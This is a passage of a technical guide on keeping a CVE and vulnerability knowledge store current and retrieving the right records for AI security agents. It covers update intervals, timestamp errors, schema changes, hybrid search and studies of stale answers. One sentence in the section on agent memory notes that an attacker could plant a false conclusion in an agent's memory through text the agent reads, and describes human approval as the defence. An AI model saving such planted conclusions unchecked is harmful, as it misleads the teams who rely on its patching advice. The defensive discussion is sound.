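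A rejected record should not appear in ordinary searches, but a lookup by identifier should return it with the reason for the rejection. The store should also keep the description from before the rejection, because an old ticket or an agent's note may depend on it.

Data derived from a record also needs to be updated when the record changes. Suppose a vendor first describes a flaw as a crash, then corrects this to remote code execution. If the job updates the text but not the embedding, a search for remote code execution may miss the record, because the embedding was computed from the old text. A summary saved before the correction would still mention only a crash. If the system keeps a graph linking each record to the affected products and the servers running them, failing to update it when the affected versions change can leave a link to a safe server or omit one to a vulnerable server.

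A simple safeguard is to save a checksum of the source record with each derived item. A checksum is a short code computed from a piece of text, and it changes when the text does. If the saved checksum no longer matches the record, the system should use the record itself until it has rebuilt the derived item.

The checksum should cover only the fields that went into the item. The February rewrite, which CVE Program (2026) posts had announced, put the dates in historical records into a single format, for example 2025-07-11T19:32:03.983Z. A checksum of the whole file would have changed for every rewritten record, and the system would have recomputed many embeddings from identical text.

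### Two dates for every fact

Each statement in the store should have a source date, when the source published it, and an import date, when the store received it. Database designers call this a bitemporal design. It requires the job to add new versions without overwriting old ones.

The change history in NVD's *CVE-2026-0810* (2026) shows how a record can change after it enters the database. The flaw is in gix-date, a date-handling library for Rust. Red Hat's record reached the NVD on 26 January 2026 with severity metrics that give a CVSS score of 6.8. On 13 February, NIST added the product name, the fixed version and a score of 7.1. Red Hat changed its metrics to match NIST's on 26 February.

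Now suppose that a company's store imports changes every midnight, but that the job fails from 25 February and recovers on 2 March.

| Statement | Source date | Import date |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat: severity 6.8 | 26 January | 27 January |
| NIST: severity 7.1; versions before 0.12.0 affected | 13 February | 14 February |
| Red Hat: severity 7.1 | 26 February | 2 March |

Suppose that on 28 February a security agent selects all flaws with a score of at least 7 for urgent patching, using the score from the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Red Hat, the CNA for one flaw, has corrected its score from 6.8 to 7.1, but the import failed and the store still has 6.8, so the agent leaves the flaw out. In April, a reviewer can trace the omission with two queries. Red Hat's latest score with an import date on or before 28 February is 6.8, which is what the agent had. Its latest score with a source date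 on or before 28 February is 7.1, so the reviewer should examine the failed import, not the model. If both queries had returned 7.1, the fault would lie in the filter or the model.

If the store kept only the latest version, the reviewer would see 7.1 and no sign of the omission. To reconstruct exactly what the model received, the company also has to keep old versions of summaries or log the text the system placed in the model's input.

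Go's developers needed something similar for their database in 2022. Their program contained a built-in list of false positives, and Amsterdam (2022), in *internal/worker*, added the time of the Git change to each CVE record so the program could tell which was newer. Neil (2022), in *internal/database*, filled in reports' missing publication dates from the Git history. This is a sensible fallback, but a store that does the same should label the date as inferred.

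The source date must be the date of the statement itself, not the date someone reserved the CVE identifier. Jericho (2022), in *CVE ID Created Date != Much of Anything*, criticised the security company SanSec for concluding from a reservation date that Adobe had known about a flaw for weeks.

A publisher may also alter records it has already published. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* accuses China's national vulnerability database of doing this to hide the role of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. A company that saves each version it imports, along with the import date, could show what such a source had published earlier.

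### How many records are missing between updates

More than 100,000 CVE records had been published in 2026 by 18 November, the 322nd day of the year (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). That is about 311 a day. If records arrive at a steady rate *r* per day and the store updates every *T* days, the number missing grows from zero just after an update to *rT* just before the next one. At a random moment, the store is therefore missing *rT*/2 records on average. With hourly updates, *rT* is 311/24, or about 13.

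| Update interval | Missing on average (311 a day) | Missing at worst (311 a day) | Missing on average (November's 574 a day) | Missing at worst (574 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 6 | 13 | 12 | 24 |
| Daily | 155 | 311 | 287 | 574 |
| Monthly (30 days) | 4,658 | 9,317 | 8,612 | 17,223 |

The result depends heavily on the period. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 records in the first eight months of the year, or 238 a day. At that rate, the figures for 311 a day would be about a quarter lower. November's rate is the better guide for a store built now. The worst case is higher than the table shows, because CNAs often publish in batches.

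Most of the missing records describe vulnerabilities that attackers will never exploit. If attackers exploit 1.4% of vulnerabilities, as VulnCheck finds, then at November's rate an hourly job usually lacks no records of exploited vulnerabilities, while a daily job lacks about eight at worst and a monthly job about 241.

A genuine exploit for React2Shell appeared about 30 hours after its CVE record was published on 3 December 2025. A job that ran every midnight would have imported the record almost a day before the exploit, while one that ran on the first of each month would have imported it four weeks after. Daily updates are a reasonable minimum for answering questions. Hourly updates from the CVE list take little more work, and an agent that acts on its own should have them.

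The calculation counts only new records, but old ones change too. RogoLabs' *CVE Update Analysis Report* measured the time from publication to update for 301,671 records and found a median of 1,268 days. Only 26.4% of the updates came within a year of publication. Many of the updates were probably bulk edits, so the figures overstate how often the substance of a record changes. Even so, a job that fetches only new records, even every hour, will slowly accumulate stale ones.

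It also leaves out late enrichment. NIST took almost 18 days to add a product name to the gix-date record, and until then the field was empty even in a perfectly synchronised copy of the NVD. Many records now wait indefinitely for enrichment, and NIST no longer re-analyses every record that changes. The NVD's query interface and its older download files can also differ for a while. When the NVD began adding data from ADPs in November 2024, NIST said the additions would appear immediately in the query interface but over several days in the download files.

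### MITRE's wrong timestamps

*MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 18 November 2026) reports that a legacy system caused the errors and that MITRE plans to retire it in 2027. MITRE runs the CVE list and is also the "CNA of last resort", which publishes records for flaws that no other CNA covers. The 87% applies only to MITRE's own records, not to the whole list.

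Such errors can make a store miss records if it is updated in the most obvious way, by requesting everything published since the last run. Suppose a job runs each day at noon, and on Tuesday morning MITRE publishes a record with a timestamp from the previous Saturday. Tuesday's run requests records published since Monday noon, so it misses the new one. Each later run starts from a later time, so the record never enters the store, even though the job reports success every day. Overlapping the windows by two hours would not help, because the timestamp is three days off.

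A timestamp that is too late can do more damage if the job starts its next run from the newest date it has received. If a record imported on Tuesday is dated Friday, the next run would skip every record from the days between. A job should therefore start from the time it sent its last successful request, which NVD's instructions already advise noting.

The better remedy for the CVE list is to follow changes in its Git repository, because Git detects a new or altered file regardless of the date inside it. For the NVD, a query by modification date uses the NVD's own clock instead of MITRE's. The weekly comparison of identifiers will find anything these methods miss. These steps don't correct the source date of a MITRE record, so the store should mark that date as doubtful and use the import date when it reconstructs past knowledge.

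In September 2024, the CVE Program corrected wrong dates in about 27,000 older records. It also warned at the time of date discrepancies in about 515 records that MITRE had published in May and June 2024, and that notice was still posted in August 2026. A store should keep a history of dates too, because a source may correct them like any other field.

### Changes of format

The CWE catalog of weakness types was due to move to version 5.0 on 28 October 2026. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) warned that the new data format, Schema 8.0, would include breaking changes, which can stop existing software from reading the data correctly. One change renames "Category" to "Grouping". An import script that looks for categories in the new file would find none, and many scripts would treat this as an empty list instead of an error. An analyst could still look up a single weakness type, but a question about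 a family of them might return nothing.

Other changes can cause partial losses. Each weakness type lists the phases of development in which the flaw can arise. Some entries had room for only one phase, but the new format allows several. In draft test data from CWE (2026), one entry lists both "Implementation" and "Build and Compilation", and another lists the custom phase "Prompting" for AI systems. A script written for the old format might keep the first phase and drop the rest. The draft file also declares the version 7 namespace, a label that identifies the format, but points to the version 8.0 schema. A script that chose its parser by namespace would choose the wrong one, unless CWE corrected this before release.

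CWE planned to publish version 4.21 alongside 5.0 for software that needs the old format. A builder can use 4.21 while testing 5.0, though 4.21 gives some of the new information only in free-text notes. A script that always downloads the latest version could switch to the new format before the builder has tested it.

The CVE record format has changed less disruptively. Version 5.2.0, introduced in October 2025, added package URLs, which identify software packages more directly than CPE names do. The CVE Program called the change non-breaking, but a script that ignores unknown fields will not import package URLs, so it will miss a useful way to match records to products.

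Validation can also be too strict. A script that expects four or five digits after the year would reject CVE-2026-111357. According to 0dayNews' *Track Record*, CISA added that vulnerability to the KEV catalog on 30 October 2026, so the script would have discarded the record of a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. This is a good reason to set failed records aside for someone to review.

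### Signs that a feed has stopped

A job that finishes normally every hour but imports nothing useful is harder to notice than one that crashes. For example, the CVE Program stopped updating its old CSV, HTML and XML downloads on 30 June 2024. A script that read a leftover copy of these files would have found them well-formed and reported no error.

| Signal | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The newest record is older than usual for that weekday and hour | The feed has stopped, or the job is reading a cached copy |
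| The NVD's "modified" file has the same modification time for several two-hour cycles | The NVD has stopped producing the file |
| The file's size or checksum differs from the one the NVD published | The download is damaged or incomplete |
| New records arrive but no old record ever changes | The job selects by publication date and misses revisions |
| A field is suddenly empty in most new records | The format has changed |
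| The number of records that fail validation jumps | The format has changed, or the validation is too strict |
| The store's total falls behind the source's total | The job is losing pages or skipping records |
| The CVE list has records from several hours ago that the NVD copy lacks | The NVD import has stopped |
| All EPSS scores are the same as yesterday's | The EPSS import has stopped |

The second and third checks can use the small companion file that the NVD publishes for each download. It lists the download's modification time, size and checksum, so a job can check for changes without downloading the data.

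No single signal is conclusive. On 14 June 2026, Glexia, which mirrors the CVE list, saved an official hourly file of only 22 bytes, the size of an empty zip file. The file covered the first two hours of a Sunday, so perhaps no record had changed, but a fault at the source could have produced the same file. The job should accept one empty file and raise an alarm if the next few are also empty, or if the Git repository contains changes missing from the files.

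The threshold also has to suit the feed. At November's rate, a weekday with no new CVE records would almost certainly mean a fault. The KEV catalog gains about 19 entries a month, so several days without a new entry are normal, and the job should check whether its copy matches CISA's rather than wait for new entries.

The alarm should run separately from the import job and go off when it receives no report of success, since a job that never starts cannot report its own failure. The system should also include the time of each feed's last successful update in the model's input. An analyst who asks about a product can then learn, for example, that the store listed no vulnerabilities for it as of Tuesday at 14:00, and decide whether that is recent enough.

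## Storing records and retrieving the right one

An up-to-date store is of little use if the system retrieves the wrong record. Builders choose among six designs, and many systems combine several.

| Design | How it finds an answer | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured database | Matches exact values in fields such as identifier or product | Questions that name an identifier or a product | Finds nothing if a name differs or a field is empty |
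| Keyword search | Ranks records by the words they share with the question | Product names, function names, error messages | Misses the same idea in other words |
| Vector search | Ranks records by the similarity of their embeddings | Questions in the user's own words | Confuses records that sound alike |
| Hybrid search | Merges the keyword and vector rankings | A mix of both kinds of question | Cannot compare version numbers |
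| Knowledge graph | Follows stored links between records | Questions with several steps, such as from a flaw to its weakness type to an attack technique | Depends on correct, current links |
| Model weights | Generates an answer from training | Skills such as classifying a flaw | No dates, no sources, no easy correction |

Nie and colleagues counted the kinds of memory used in the 100 papers on security agents they reviewed, and an agent could have more than one kind. All the agents relied on the model's weights, 60 kept task notes in the model's input, 57 had a store that outlasts a session, and 10 had a knowledge graph. Only 25 used a knowledge base about vulnerabilities. These counts show how often researchers use each design but don't measure how well it works.

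Keyword search commonly uses a formula called BM25, which scores a record higher the more of the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight than common ones. The usual reason for combining this with vector search, given in *VulTriage* (2026), is that vector search handles differences in wording, while keyword search ensures that terms such as "buffer overflow" count.

A hybrid has to merge the results of vector search and keyword search. It can take a weighted average of the two scores. *RAVEN* (Jamwal, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes vulnerability reports, gives vector search a weight of 0.6 and keyword search 0.4. BM25 keyword scores have no fixed upper limit, so the builder must first put both scores on the same scale. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this problem by using only each record's position in the two lists. *CortexCTI* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues,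 2026) gives a record 1/(60 + position) for each list and adds the two numbers.

CortexCTI also has a knowledge graph, which links a CVE record to a weakness type only if the official record states the link and both entries exist. Links that a model infers from prose are much less reliable. When the model that built the graph matched passages in threat reports to attack techniques, it scored 0.649 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing answers. A wrong inferred link can pass every automatic check because the technique it points to exists. A builder should therefore store official and inferred links separately.

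### Why vector search alone fails

Vector search works best when texts about different things use different words, but CVE records for different flaws often use similar ones. CVE-2025-55182 and CVE-2025-55183 are different flaws, but their identifiers differ by only one digit, so an embedding may barely separate them. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) detects CVE identifiers in the question and adds 1.0 to the score of every document that contains a match. This helps, but it also raises the score of documents that merely mention the identifier. Looking up the identifier as a database key avoids this because it returns only the matching record.

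The descriptions are also alike by design. McCann's *From vulnerability report to CVE draft in minutes* shows the standard template used by the software company Elastic: a type of problem in a component of a product allows an attacker to cause some harm by some method. Descriptions of buffer overflows in two routers may differ only in the names and version numbers, which determine whether a company is affected.

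Retrieval can also fail because the document with the answer does not resemble the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a flaw in the JavaScript library lodash is still unpatched. The original disclosure closely matches the question and states that no fix is available. The release note announcing the fix, published two months later, ranks 420th among 2,300 documents because it uses different words from the question.

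Bacellar compared vector search with a two-stage method on security advisories. The two-stage method finds a relevant document, then looks up other documents about the same package and flaw and checks which ones supersede it. Vector search gave a correct and current result within its top five documents for 27% of questions, compared with 97.5% for the two-stage method. Answering from the vector search results, GPT-4o-mini said that no patch existed in 39% of cases where one did. The two-stage method reduced this to 16%, so retrieving the right document does not guarantee the right answer. The test focused on cases where a later document overrides an earlier one, so the error rate on everyday questions is probably lower.

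Hybrid search, which combines keyword and vector matching, does not work best on every kind of text. *HackerSignal* (2026) ran 1,990 queries against 340,000 documents to find the matching CVE. The hybrid ranked the right one first for 67.9% of queries, more often than any other method. The study also measured mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 for a correct result in first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. The hybrid scored 0.95 on text from GitHub advisories but only 0.29 on text from ExploitDB, an archive of exploit code, where one vector model scored 0.46. Keyword matching probably lowered the hybrid's score there because exploit code shares few words with the description of the flaw. Builders should therefore test on the kinds of text their users will enter.

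About a quarter of the queries contained the correct CVE identifier, yet removing identifiers changed the average score by at most 0.004. Either those queries were easy without the identifier or the searches made little use of it. An exact lookup on the identifier would have found the right record for each of those queries.

### One question through three kinds of search

Suppose a developer asks whether version 0.9.3 of gix-date, a Rust date library, has a known vulnerability. It does, because CVE-2026-0810 affects all versions before 0.12.0.

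An exact lookup for "gix-date" in the NVD's product field would have found nothing until NIST filled in that field on 13 February 2026. Even when the lookup finds the record, the version comparison can still be wrong. A program that compares versions as text, character by character, puts 0.9.3 after 0.12.0 because 9 is greater than 1, so it would wrongly report that the developer already has the fix. Language models make similar mistakes. NVIDIA's *Applying Generative AI for CVE Analysis at an Enterprise Scale* reports that the company's model had trouble recognizing that version 1.9.1 comes before 1.10, so its engineers built a comparison tool for the model to use.

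Vector search may return records about other date libraries or other Rust packages. The version number has little effect on the question's embedding, so a question about version 0.12.0 would retrieve nearly the same records, even though its answer is the opposite.

A hybrid of keyword and vector search is more likely to find the record because "gix-date" is a rare word. If the record comes 1st by keyword and 8th by vector, reciprocal rank fusion gives it a score of 1/61 + 1/68, or 0.0311. A record about a related package that comes 3rd by keyword and 2nd by vector scores 1/63 + 1/62, or 0.0320, and ranks above it. This does little harm if the model receives the top five records, but it matters if the model receives only one. Including the version number in the query can also distort the keyword ranking, because "0.9.3" matches any record that contains it, even one for an unrelated product,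 while the gix-date record may give only the upper limit of 0.12.0.

If the developer asks about a library with no known flaws, an exact lookup returns nothing, but a ranked search still returns several records about other products unless the builder sets a minimum score. The model may then attribute one of those products' flaws to the library.

A safer procedure combines the methods and leaves the comparison to ordinary code:

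1. Look up the product under every name the store has for it, including its package URL, its CPE name and the CNA's name.
2. If that finds nothing, run a hybrid search, but accept a record only if it names the product.
3. Retrieve every other document in the store with the same identifier, so that a later correction or release note reaches the model too.
4. Compare the versions in code, using the ordering rules of the package system.
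5. For Linux packages, check whether the distributor has added the fix to an older version. This is called backporting, and a simple version check would flag such a package as vulnerable.
6. Answer "affected", "not affected" or "unknown", and show the record behind the answer.

### Evidence on mixed threat data

In *CTIConnect*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,860 questions from CVE, CWE, two catalogs of attack methods and 321 reports by security vendors. They tested ten models on 691 of the questions with no retrieval, with plain vector search, and with a method designed for each type of question.

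| Type of question | No retrieval | Vector search | Tailored method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link an entry in one catalog to another, such as a CVE record to its weakness type | 4.5 | 65 | 97 |
| Match a passage in a report to a catalog entry | 49 | 54 | 58.5 |
| Combine several reports | Not tested | 48 | 55 |

*Average score out of 100. The first two rows use F1, and a model graded the answers in the third.*

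For the linking questions, the correct entry's average rank in plain vector search was 4.2, among others that were nearly as similar to the query. The tailored method also used vector search, but the model first rewrote the query in the vocabulary of the target catalog. With GPT-4o, the tailored method scored 0.977 on these questions, compared with 0.677 for plain vector search. General improvements helped much less. Having a second model reorder the results raised the plain search score to 0.708, and up to three rounds of refined searches raised it to 0.732.

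Poor retrieval can give worse results than no retrieval. When matching report passages to attack techniques, GPT-5 scored 0.83 without retrieval, 0.74 with plain vector search, and 0.90 with the tailored method. Cheng and colleagues explain that a wrongly retrieved entry easily becomes part of a wrong answer in this task.

Many of the linking questions don't need a similarity search, because the CVE record already includes the weakness type. CortexCTI, from the same research group, lets an agent look up the record and follow its official link. When linking CVEs to weakness types, GPT-5.4 scored 0.66 by searching plain files and 0.98 with CortexCTI. Its average across all nine tasks rose from 0.609 to 0.832. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, averaged 0.743 with CortexCTI, higher than GPT-5.4 with plain files, which suggests that a better store can matter more than a better model for this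 kind of work.

CortexCTI's lead over the earlier tailored methods is much smaller. On a sample of 150 questions, CortexCTI scored 0.836, the three tailored methods together 0.823, and plain vector search 0.705. Its main advantage over the tailored methods is that it handles every type of question in one system. Its graph contained only 3,011 CVE records, about 1% of the full list, and a full store would have many more near-duplicates. None of the nine tasks involves checking whether a particular version is affected, so the results provide little evidence of how well CortexCTI would answer the question that companies ask most often.

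### Checking answers against the NVD and CWE

*ProveRAG*, an earlier system that first appeared in 2024, also had the model check its own answers. Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues (2025) tested it on 482 critical vulnerabilities from 2024, all newer than GPT-4o-mini's training data. They asked GPT-4o-mini how an attacker could exploit each vulnerability and how to mitigate it. The model then compared its answer with the NVD, the CWE catalog and linked pages, and labelled it accurate, hallucinated or incomplete, giving a reason and the matching passages.

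Without retrieval, the model rated 11% of its exploitation answers and 6% of its mitigation answers as accurate. With text from the NVD alone, the figures were 99% and 29%. Adding CWE, which contains general advice on mitigation, raised the mitigation figure to 54%, but also adding the linked pages lowered it to 47%. These tests gave the model the ten most similar chunks of text, each up to 15,000 characters long. When the model instead read each source in turn and summarised the relevant parts, the mitigation figure rose to 79%.

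ProveRAG got its best scores, 99% for exploitation and 97% for mitigation, after Fayyazi and colleagues added a structured vulnerability database from the security company Aqua. However, they used the database both for writing the answers and for grading them, and used the same model for both steps. The scores therefore measure how closely the answers agree with their sources, not whether the advice works, so an answer based on a false record would also have scored well. ProveRAG's lasting idea is to show the supporting passage beside each answer so that an analyst can check it.

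### The case for knowledge in the weights

Some developers train a model on security data instead of, or as well as, giving it a store of records. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco model with 8 billion parameters. Cisco started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that it had already trained further on 8 billion tokens of security text. It then trained the model on about two million worked examples, over a quarter of them about security, and with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

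On a test that asks for the weakness type of a CVE record, the model scored 75.3%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-5 and 68.4% for a general Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When Yang and colleagues repeated the task with 3,000 recent entries that the model had not seen in training, it effectively tied with GPT-5, scoring 70.4% to GPT-5's 70.1%. On questions that require several steps of reasoning about threats, the model scored 41.1%, compared with 64.3% for GPT-5.

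The result on unseen entries is the best argument for this kind of training because it shows that the model learned a skill rather than just memorising records. The model can suggest a weakness type when a record lacks one, which is useful now that NIST enriches so few records. But it would be wrong in roughly three cases out of ten, so the store should label the suggestion as model output and replace it when an official value arrives. If the record already states the weakness type, looking it up takes less computation and is more reliable.

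Without retrieval, GPT-5 scored 72.8% in Cisco's test but only 15 out of 100 in CTIConnect, although both describe the task as finding the weakness type from a CVE description. Differences in the questions, prompts or scoring presumably explain much of the gap, so the near-zero scores in CTIConnect do not prove that models know almost nothing about weakness types.

### How NVIDIA and Elastic retrieve records

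NVIDIA publishes software in containers, which are packages that include most of what a program needs to run. In May 2024, it described an internal system that started when someone uploaded a container. An ordinary scanner listed the CVE identifiers that might apply. For each one, a model wrote a checklist, an agent worked through it, and other models summarised the result. These steps took about 41 model calls per vulnerability. An analyst then made the decision, and a colleague reviewed it.

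NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Analysis for Container Security*, updated in April 2026, documents a newer version that other companies can install. It divides the work among four agents:

- The researcher queries the NVD, GitHub's advisories, OSV, vendors' advisories and the web, then writes a report on the vulnerability.
- The container analyser inspects the files in the container, so the system need not trust a separate software inventory.
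- The exploitability analyser first uses fixed checks to establish whether the package is present, whether its version is vulnerable and whether the distributor has backported a fix. It stops if the flaw clearly does not apply, and uses a model to trace the code only in unclear cases.
- The last agent turns the findings into a standard statement that the container is affected or not affected. If the analysis is incomplete, the status is "unknown".

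This order suits both methods because code compares versions reliably and a model is better at judging whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable function. The documentation gives no error rate and tells users to have a security analyst check all output.

The researcher queries public sources when a question arises, so the company does not have to synchronise a full copy, but the answer depends on what those sources contain at that moment. The system also caches each agent's output by default to avoid repeating resource-intensive work. A company that uses it should have corrected CVE records trigger a new analysis, or the cache will return results based on the old records.

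Elastic's agent drafts security advisories and their CVE descriptions. In early tests, the model often invented plausible CWE numbers. Elastic now keeps searchable copies of CWE and of a catalog of attack patterns, and crawls the originals on a schedule. The agent searches for candidates, fetches the full entry by its identifier, and uses an outside website only if the local copy fails. McCann says the agent is also instructed to produce a complete draft without asking questions, using its own judgement where the input has gaps. A person reviews the draft before publication. This review matters beyond Elastic because other databases import the published record automatically.

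### What should accompany each passage

A model that receives a bare paragraph cannot tell which flaw it describes or whether it is still valid. The system should attach the following details, shown here for NIST's entry on the gix-date flaw in the store with nightly imports:

| Detail | Example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-0810 | Applying the text to a similar flaw |
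| Source of the statement | NIST, through the NVD | Presenting NIST's product list as Red Hat's |
| Source date and import date | 13 and 14 February 2026 | Presenting an old statement as current |
| State and any "disputed" tag | Published | Reporting a rejected record as a live flaw |
| Location in the original | Field name or character positions | Leaving a reviewer unable to check the quotation |

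This matters most for long advisories that the system splits into chunks. RAVEN's basic method cuts documents into pieces of 2,000 characters. A piece from the middle of an advisory might include an instruction to update to version 4.2 but not the product's name. RAVEN can have a model write a short introduction for each piece, but for vulnerability data the import script can copy the details above from the record's fields. Copying takes less computation and cannot introduce an invented identifier. Most CVE descriptions are short enough to keep whole.

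CortexCTI stores the exact character positions of all 688 passages from its threat reports. If a stored passage differs from the original by even one byte, the system rejects the build. This proves that a quoted passage is genuine, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the answer. Code can similarly check the output by flagging any CVE identifier in the answer that was not in the retrieved passages or the question.

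### When an agent can write to the memory

An agent that saves its findings can add facts that no public source has, such as which servers have no internet connection. Nie and colleagues found that 7 of the 100 papers describe saving new results such as reports or patches, and 42 describe revising memory, plans or preferences after feedback.

A temporary mistake can become a lasting one if an agent saves it to memory. Suppose an agent looked up gix-date 0.9.3 on 28 January 2026, found no product entry in its NVD copy and saved the note "gix-date 0.9.3 has no known vulnerabilities". By March, NIST has added the entry and the store holds the correct record. When a developer asks about that version, a search over notes and records together may still rank the note first, because it contains both the library's name and the exact version in the question. If a second agent repeats the claim in a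 report, later searches will find two documents that agree, although both rest on one failed lookup.

Separating notes from records prevents much of this. Only the import job should be able to change source records, while agents write to a separate collection. Each note should list the agent that wrote it, the date, and the version of every record it relied on. When one of those records changes, the system can mark the note for review. The gix-date note relied on no record, so this check would have missed it. For that reason, notes that report finding nothing should expire within a day or so. The system should also search the source records every time, even when a note seems to answer the question.

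Some agents test a result before they keep it. Nie and colleagues describe one that checks whether its claims about a program's data flow are consistent before it accepts a bug report. A version range is easy to check this way, but a conclusion such as "this server is safe to leave unpatched" usually is not. A person should approve such conclusions before other agents can use them. Approval also makes it harder for an attacker to plant a false conclusion through text the agent reads.

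Information is hardest to remove when it is stored in a model's weights. NVIDIA's 2024 system added approved exemptions and analysts' corrections to the data for retraining its models. This data can teach a model to reason better, but an exemption may hold only for one version of one container. If the next version makes the vulnerable code reachable, a model trained on the exemption may still treat the flaw as harmless.

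## Finding and correcting stale knowledge in a model's answers

The model can give an outdated answer even when the store is current and the search finds the right record. One cause is the model's training data. Suppose a vendor announces that version 4.2 fixes a flaw, then finds the fix incomplete and changes its advisory to 4.3. A model that learned the original advisory in training may answer 4.2 even with the corrected record in its input. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

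The search can also return old and new versions of a record together. A store that keeps past versions for reviewers has two Red Hat severity scores for the gix-date flaw, 6.8 from January 2026 and 7.1 from 26 February. The two versions are otherwise almost identical, so their embeddings are too. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both texts are about equally similar to a question about the limit, so similarity alone cannot show which is in force.

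An agent can also reuse a conclusion it saved earlier. CISA's alert of 13 February 2026, which Greig cites, announced that the agency had added CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, to its KEV catalog. An agent that looked up the flaw on 12 February might have saved the note "not known to be exploited". If the agent reads its notes first, the flaw will stay low in the patching queue no matter how often the store synchronises.

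These causes need different repairs. A builder can tell them apart by repeating the question with different inputs:

1. Turn off the agent's notes. If the answer is now correct, a saved note caused the error.
2. Give the model only the current record. If that corrects the answer, the cause was another passage in the input, probably an older version.
3. If the answer is still outdated, ask again with no record at all. If the model gives the same old value, it probably learned that value in training.

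A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each step needs several attempts.

### What one outdated passage does

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of mixing versions. The researchers compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and had a model write a question about each. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0, and a wrong answer −1. The table shows average scores, as percentages, when the model being tested received three passages.

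| Model | Current passage and two irrelevant ones | Current passage, one outdated and one irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1 | 34.6 |

The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prioritise the most current information. Dates in the input were therefore not enough for these models. All three are from 2024, and newer models probably do better.

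When the current passage was accompanied only by irrelevant ones, each model answered wrongly about 4% to 5% of the time. All the questions concerned facts that had recently changed, so this is a rough upper limit on how often the models repeated an old answer from training despite having the current passage. In this experiment, mixed versions caused far more errors than old training data.

The order of the passages also mattered. When given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B scored 83.9 with the current one first and 61.0 with it last, while Qwen scored 7.8 with the current one first and 61.5 with it last. Because the better order differed between the models, a builder has to test it on the model in use.

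Ranking older documents lower in search results solves only part of the problem. In HoH, this cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current document in the top five from 87% to 70%.

Age is a poor criterion for judging whether a CVE record is stale, because a record unchanged since 2019 may still be current. A better method is to group versions by CVE identifier and source, and exclude the superseded ones before ranking the search results. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks versions explicitly and answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for plain retrieval. Old versions should reach the model only when the question is about the past, such as which score the company had on 28 February.

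Sometimes the model needs both the current and the outdated version. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether models could tell which passage was which. Llama 70B answered wrongly in 73% of cases where it identified neither passage correctly, 36% where it identified only the outdated one, 23% where it identified only the current one, and 4% where it identified both. These are correlations, but they suggest labelling the valid version as current as well as marking the old one as superseded.

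### Training a model to prefer the newer record

Another approach is to change the model itself. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, built a system called CRVA-TGRAG that combines retrieval with training on revised CVE records. They counted more than 30,000 changed records among over 200,000 vulnerabilities from the past decade, or about 15%.

The paper's dataset pairs the text of CVE list and NVD records before and after a change, with a model's summary of the differences. The introduction puts its size at 1,260 pairs, but the data section describes 3,332 changed records from before 2024 and selects the 1,060 with high severity.

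The system splits documents where the topic shifts, so that text about one CVE usually stays together, and attaches the CVE identifier to each piece. To retrieve pieces, it combines keyword search (weighted 0.75) with vector search (weighted 0.25). Keyword search gets the larger weight because every question contains a CVE identifier.

The training step uses direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example consists of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Here the preferred answer comes from the record after the change, and the rejected one from the record before it. DPO compares the model in training with a fixed copy of the original, called the reference, and adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

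loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(new) / P_ref(new)) − log(P(old) / P_ref(old)) ] )

P(new) is the probability the model in training gives the preferred answer, and P_ref(new) is the probability the reference model gives the same answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model must stay to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the new answer and halves that of the old one, the loss falls to 0.626 with a β of 0.1. The loss favors whichever answer the developer marked as preferred, and the formula has no term for dates or truth.

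Zhou and colleagues trained two small open models this way, Llama 3 8B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. For comparison, they tested five models without retrieval (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Medium) and GPT-4o-mini with retrieval. Correctness measures agreement with a reference answer. Faithfulness is the share of claims in an answer that follow from the retrieved text.

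| Method | Model | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Five general models | 0.29 to 0.36 | Not applicable |
| Preference training only | Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | Not applicable |
| Preference training only | Mistral 8B | 0.24 | Not applicable |
| Basic retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Improved retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Improved retrieval and preference training | Llama 3 8B | 0.83 | 0.75 |
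| Improved retrieval and preference training | Mistral 8B | 0.88 | 0.76 |

In the paper's main result, correctness rose from 0.36 to 0.88 and faithfulness from 0.49 to 0.76. These figures are from the results table, because the introduction mistakenly swaps the two pairs.

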